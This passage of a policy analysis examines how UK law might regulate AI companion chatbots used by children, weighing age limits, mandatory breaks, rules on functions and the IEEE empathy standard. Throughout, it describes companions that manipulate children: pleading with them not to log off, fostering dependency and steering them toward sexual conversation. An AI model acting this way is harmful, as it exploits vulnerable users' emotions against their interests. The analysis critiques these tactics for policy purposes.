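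A month later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the formal response to the consultation, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). In it, the government promised mandatory breaks for under-18s and action on harmful mental-health advice, with a ban on children using certain services as a last resort. It also promised to "act swiftly" to make all chatbots deal with illegal content. Chatbots used in business or customer service would be exempt, and regulations would define the rest.

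Online safety then moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026), delivered on 8 September, its secretary of state promised legislation to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices. The plan for breaks seems to have survived the move, because the department's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated ten days later, included a question about how the breaks would work.

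| Measure | Date | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content | 29 April | Law, but apparently unused |
| Power to restrict children's access to online services or features | 29 April | Law; first regulations, on social media, due by the end of 2026 |
| Ban on under-18s using sexual chatbots | 15 June | Promised |
| Age checks for sexually explicit features of assistants | 15 June | Promised |
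| Duties on illegal content for every chatbot | Repeated in July | Promised |
| Mandatory breaks for under-18s | July | Promised; length and frequency undecided |
| Action on harmful mental-health advice | July | Government considering options |
| Amendments to Ofcom's codes of practice | 16 November | Before Parliament |

MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) dates the announcement of the breaks to 15 July. The government promised the later regulations within a year of its response and expects the social media ban to start in spring 2027, so the rules on chatbots could arrive several months after the ban.

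The amended codes will come sooner but will do little about companions. Parliament has 40 days to object to them, and they take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they can't apply before mid-January. Murray didn't mention chatbots in his statement to Parliament, but he said Ofcom would consult in spring 2027 on using detection technology against more kinds of harm.

Ofcom may want broader powers. The notice for its appearance before the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October said MPs could ask whether the law and the regulator could keep up with AI. Cheshire, who appeared with Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, said in his opening answer that Ofcom would not give up when it reached the limits of the Act, and might ask the government for more powers. The transcript, *The work of Ofcom* (2026), shows that his example of such a limit was a suicide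 forum. He mentioned Grok only to show how hard it can be to establish the facts, because Ofcom had to investigate to find out what the chatbot had done. He also said Ofcom needed more resources, particularly for the social media ban. Supervising every companion app would add to that need.

### The argument for new law

The argument for extending the law to companions has five steps:

1. Many children use chatbots.
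2. Some of them use chatbots for company.
3. The design of a conversation can harm a child even if no single message would.
4. The Online Safety Act is built around types of service and kinds of content.
5. The Act therefore leaves a gap, which new law should fill.

Ofcom's 81% figure for children's chatbot use is a weak argument for regulation because most of that use is for questions and schoolwork. With so many children using chatbots, a badly drafted rule would also inconvenience many of them. Supporters of new law can reply that the figure only has to show that children are a large part of the market, so companies can't treat them as rare users of a product for adults.

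Far fewer children use chatbots for company, about 7% of those online. That is still more than half a million children, and safety rules often protect a minority. For example, manufacturers have to sew buttons onto toys properly, even though a loose button is dangerous mainly to children young enough to swallow it. The small share is a reason to keep the rule narrow, rather than a reason not to require changes to a popular product.

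The claim about harm is the easiest to attack, because the trials tested adults and mostly found small average effects, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls the evidence on children's development and critical thinking inconclusive. These gaps matter more for some rules than for others. A ban on companions for under-18s would need good evidence that they do children more harm than good. Much less evidence is needed to ban companions from begging a child not to log off, because the child would lose almost nothing. The Harvard experiment on goodbyes showed that such tactics keep adults talking, mostly without adding to their enjoyment. That seems enough to justify the narrower ban, even without a trial on children.

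Some of the people who helped create the Act think it already allows Ofcom to do more. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November that it allows "more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work influenced the Act, said Ofcom's codes concentrated on things the Act specifically mentions, such as removing content and checking ages. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft law, also blamed Ofcom's interpretation. (The transcript is uncorrected.)

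They were discussing the Act in general, but their argument could apply to companions on services that the Act covers. A bolder reading of the Act's duties doesn't help with Maya's Robin, because Robin's company has no duties under the Act.

The Act therefore leaves out some companions, and it does not cover manipulative conversation on any service. The first gap may be smaller than it sounds, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most.

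The government's promise to close the "loophole" deals with only part of this, because it concerns illegal content. Encouraging serious self-harm is a crime in England and Wales, so the company behind Maya's Robin would have to guard against it. Encouraging an eating disorder is often legal, and telling Maya every night that her friends don't deserve her is legal too. To address those harms, ministers would have to use their separate power to restrict children's access to services or features, or ask Parliament for another power.

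Other regulators might also fill the gap. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. This helps with chatbots that pose as therapists, but a companion marketed only as a friend can give a depressed teenager the same advice without making such a claim. Woods warned the Lords committee that an entirely new system would discourage companies from complying with the present one and would take years to work. That is a good reason to amend the Act instead of replacing it.

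### What a rule could attach to

A rule could regulate what a chatbot writes, who may use it, what it does, or the relationship it offers. The table applies each approach to Robin's habit of pleading with Maya when she says goodnight.

| Basis of the rule | Example | Would it stop the pleading? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Duties on illegal content | No | It misses patterns across many messages |
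| Age | Ban on under-18s using sexual chatbots | Only by keeping Maya out | Adults have to prove their age |
| Particular functions | Mandatory breaks | Yes, if it forbids pleading | Companies can find tactics that it doesn't list |
| The relationship | A ban on simulated friendship with children | Probably | Friendship is hard to define |

Rules on content are the most familiar and give companies the clearest instructions. Age limits are simple to explain and popular. More than 90% of parents and 66% of children who answered the consultation wanted a minimum age for chatbots, though respondents chose to take part, so the figures probably overstate support in the population. But a general age limit that protected a 14-year-old from romantic conversations would also stop them getting help with French, which is a good reason for the government's refusal to put one on assistants.

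Rules on functions fit the evidence best, but lawmakers have to choose the right functions. Required breaks may be a poor choice. The government hasn't decided how often they should happen and will consult an expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner. A required break after an hour would rarely affect children's visits to mixed-use companion sites, since visits averaged six minutes in the web data from early 2025, but it would affect the heaviest users. It would also treat a boy writing a long pirate story the same as a girl whose companion keeps pressing her to stay, and it wouldn't prevent the companion from pleading before the break or sending "I missed you" after it.

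Wright told the Lords committee that Parliament had avoided a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms because such a list would go out of date almost immediately. A company forbidden to write "Please don't leave" could instead make the character fall sadly silent. But a general duty alone may be too vague to enforce, particularly if Woods is right that Ofcom concentrates on whatever the Act spells out. The most workable rule would probably require companies to assess how their chatbot's design affects children, and ban a few specific tactics, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

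A ban on companion relationships with chatbots would go furthest. In the consultation, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire and 68% of 16- to 21-year-olds saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. But a chatbot can remember a child's birthday, make jokes and ask about school even if the company doesn't call it a friend, so lawyers would have to decide which combinations of these behaviours the ban covered.

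### "Intimate functionality"

Ministers have already run into this problem. When Kendall announced the measures in June, she said the UK would be the first country to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. Other chat apps would have to restrict "intimate functionalities", according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). That phrase seems to cover emotional closeness as well as sex. The progress statement's chapter on chatbots is narrower and refers to features that enable "sexually explicit interaction". Kendall's wording might therefore cover a chatbot that plays a 15-year-old's devoted boyfriend but avoids sexual content, even though her department's wording would not.

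Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University who studies AI that responds to emotion, argued in Tech Policy Press that nobody had yet defined the phrase. McStay and Vian Bakir surveyed 1,009 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18 who used AI companions. They found them by screening 1,279 teenagers, 79% of whom were users. Ofcom's figure for using chatbots for company is far lower, mostly because the definitions differ. In McStay and Bakir's survey, 78% of users named ChatGPT as a companion.

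The most common reason for using a companion was advice. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%, though teenagers may not want to admit to them. Just over half of the users had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. Of all the teenagers screened, then, about 4% used a companion for romance or sex (0.05 × 0.79) and at least 40% had confided in an AI. A rule limited to sexual role-play would not cover most of those confidences. That isn't necessarily a fault, since two thirds of users reported no effect on their friendships and only 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with AI.

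A law on AI companions could cover a homework tutor, depending on how it defines a companion. Suppose Maya's school gives her a maths chatbot that remembers what she finds difficult. In October she types that tests make her feel sick. In November the chatbot opens a revision session with "Tests were worrying you last month, so let's start with an easy one."

If "intimate" means sexual, the tutor is plainly outside the rule, and would still be outside it if it became the only thing Maya confided in. If the word covers emotional support, the rule might forbid the tutor's helpful sentence about tests, although a good teacher would say the same. McStay proposes a third meaning, in which an intimate functionality is a design that makes a system look as though it cares when it doesn't. This would allow the sentence about tests but not "I've been worried about you all week", which is false. It is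 unclear whether it would allow "I'm sorry you felt sick", which is both a claim to a feeling and ordinary politeness.

It may be easier to regulate what the tutor does with its memory. Using a note about tests to choose an easier question is part of teaching maths, but saving the news that Ella has stopped speaking to Maya and then sending a message about it on Saturday night is not. A rule could let an educational chatbot save worries about schoolwork but stop it from starting conversations about a child's private life. According to McStay, the government's safety guidance for educational products already warns against systems that imply emotions or try to cultivate personal relationships with users.

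AI tutors may have to impose breaks, since the government has so far exempted only business and customer-service chatbots. The government could exempt tutors when it writes the definitions, but companies would then have a reason to call their companion chatbots tutors.

### The IEEE's recommended practice

The IEEE's recommended practice 7014.1-2026 gives regulators terms for this problem. It distinguishes weak empathy, in which a system detects and responds to someone's emotional state without feeling anything, from strong empathy, which includes feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. "Emulated empathy" is technology that has only weak empathy but is designed to display strong empathy. The standard identifies users' confusion between the two kinds as the harm.

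According to McStay, who chaired the group that wrote it, the document makes 29 recommendations on subjects including sycophancy, manipulation, unhealthy relationships and the protection of children. Under these recommendations, companies should explain weak empathy when someone first uses the product and again during long sessions. They should also mark replies that simulate support, look for early signs of dependency and direct distressed users to human help.

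The vocabulary covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, which helps if most teenagers confide in assistants. But McStay finds emulated empathy in every assistant tuned to sound warm, so banning it for children would come close to banning chatbots for them. The vocabulary is better suited to a duty to reduce risks. It is also voluntary, and McStay accepts that it will have little effect until regulators refer to it in codes or guidance.

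The recommendations on disclosure may achieve the least. In McStay and Bakir's survey, 77% of teenage users already knew that AI cannot feel, so a reminder would correct a false belief in less than a quarter of them. New York's law on AI companions requires companies to remind users repeatedly that they are talking to a program that cannot feel human emotion. The reminder is accurate and easy to add, but it leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. California's SB 243 regulates "companion chatbots". Such a law can impose duties on how the product behaves, but it will miss much of what McStay describes unless the definition includes assistants that people use as companions. McStay gives no evidence of either law's effect on teenagers, so the laws are more useful to Britain as examples of drafting than as proof that a particular rule works.

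### Charities, companies, privacy groups and researchers

Child-safety charities point to the imbalance between a child and a company that can test thousands of replies to find which keep people talking. A 13-year-old can't be expected to recognise a sales technique from a chatbot that talks like a friend. The Mental Health Foundation told the consultation that unlicensed chatbots, unlike therapy, "can be designed to foster dependency". The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, likened companions that steer children towards sex to established patterns of grooming. In its response, IWF (2026) welcomed the government's attention to features and functions. On this view, waiting for long trials lets companies experiment on children in the meantime.

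Companies can fairly answer that children mostly use chatbots to learn, and that vague rules will make cautious firms remove useful features while careless ones carry on as before. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, told the government that educational and accessibility chatbots built for children can be valuable. Firms need to know in advance whether their products are legal, and the term "intimate functionality" is not yet clear enough for that. Companies can also point out that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s although no British law required it. But it did so after families had sued, so its decision is weak evidence that companies will protect children voluntarily.

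Privacy and free-expression groups think part of the danger lies in enforcement. Woodhouse records the view that the Act already threatens freedom of expression, privacy and data security. Extending it to companions could make adults identify themselves before having conversations that are more private than almost anything they post on social media. A duty to detect dependency would add the risks of an archive like Character.AI's. There is also a good free-speech objection to policing role-play, because a teenager who writes a sad love story with a chatbot is writing fiction, and the state doesn't normally inspect teenagers' private writing.

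Researchers who want better evidence before a rule is made worry that a popular rule will be hard to withdraw if it fails. In the consultation, academics stressed how little is known about the effects of social media, which has been studied for much longer than companions have. The government's expert panel found that social media's harms were small on average but serious for some high-risk young people, and it considered features that promote excessive use a credible concern. If companions' harms follow the same pattern, a rule for every child could miss the few who most need help. The government planned to consult later in 2026 on giving researchers better access to companies' data. It also says Wellcome will fund independent national studies of the social media ban, but for chatbots it mentions only surveys of attitudes.

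These positions conflict less than they seem to. The charities' evidence is strongest on sexual conversation and manipulative tactics, and companies don't publicly defend either for children. The privacy objection is strongest against age checks and monitoring. A ban on chatbots making users feel guilty for leaving wouldn't need either measure if it applied to users of all ages. Researchers could test such a ban by introducing it on some services, or for some users, before others.

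### The cost of age checks

Any rule that applies only to children requires companies to know who is a child. Even if general-purpose assistants have no age limit, mandatory breaks for under-18s will require the companies that run them to distinguish a 17-year-old from an adult. The companies could check everyone's age, estimate it from how a person writes, or give all users breaks until they prove they are 18 or over. The last option would at least let adults who don't mind the breaks stay anonymous.

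The government expects the social media ban to require few new checks on adults because, according to the fact sheet, many people already have an account that is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached or uses an email address whose owner has proved their age. Account age can't yet show that a chatbot user is over 16, because ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022. A chatbot user without a credit card or an age-verified email address would probably need a face scan or an identity document.

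Some children will get round the checks. The government's July response cites research by Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check. The most common methods were entering a false date of birth (13% of 9- to 16-year-olds) and borrowing someone else's account (9%). A highly effective check should stop the first method but not necessarily the second. A child who borrows a parent's account may be worse off than before, because the chatbot will treat them as an adult.

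Strict checks can also drive children to worse products. People made this objection to age limits on VPNs, which hide a user's location, and the government decided against the limits. The NSPCC, the children's charity, was among those who argued that banning VPNs would remove useful protection without making children meaningfully safer. Companions differ from VPNs because the product itself may cause the harm. But if one app turns away a 15-year-old, they could still find another whose owner ignores British law.

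### Children with nobody else to talk to

Chatbots help some children. A 15-year-old with dyslexia told the National Youth Agency that without one she would struggle and lose self-esteem. Some respondents to the consultation said children valued being able to discuss their feelings without judgement. Of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered, 18% said young people saw chatbots as a source of emotional or mental-health support. A child who can't talk safely at home may have more to lose from a ban than a child with several close friends.

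The charities reasonably answer that the children who most need comfort may also be the least able to resist a manipulative companion, and that a chatbot that discourages them from telling an adult could leave them more isolated. The National Youth Agency itself saw risks for young people whose main or only support is a chatbot. But banning children from a service doesn't give them an adult to talk to, so ministers who do this should also make sure there is a counsellor, a youth worker or a helpline with enough staff to answer.

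The way a ban is introduced could matter as much as whom it covers. Some adult users described anxiety and disturbed sleep when their companion was briefly offline, and a ban would remove a child's companion permanently. Before closing a child's account, companies could give several weeks' notice, let the child save their conversations and direct them to human help. A rule that banned only companions' pleading with users to stay and late-night notifications would avoid most of this disruption, because children could still open the app at midnight and leave when they wanted.
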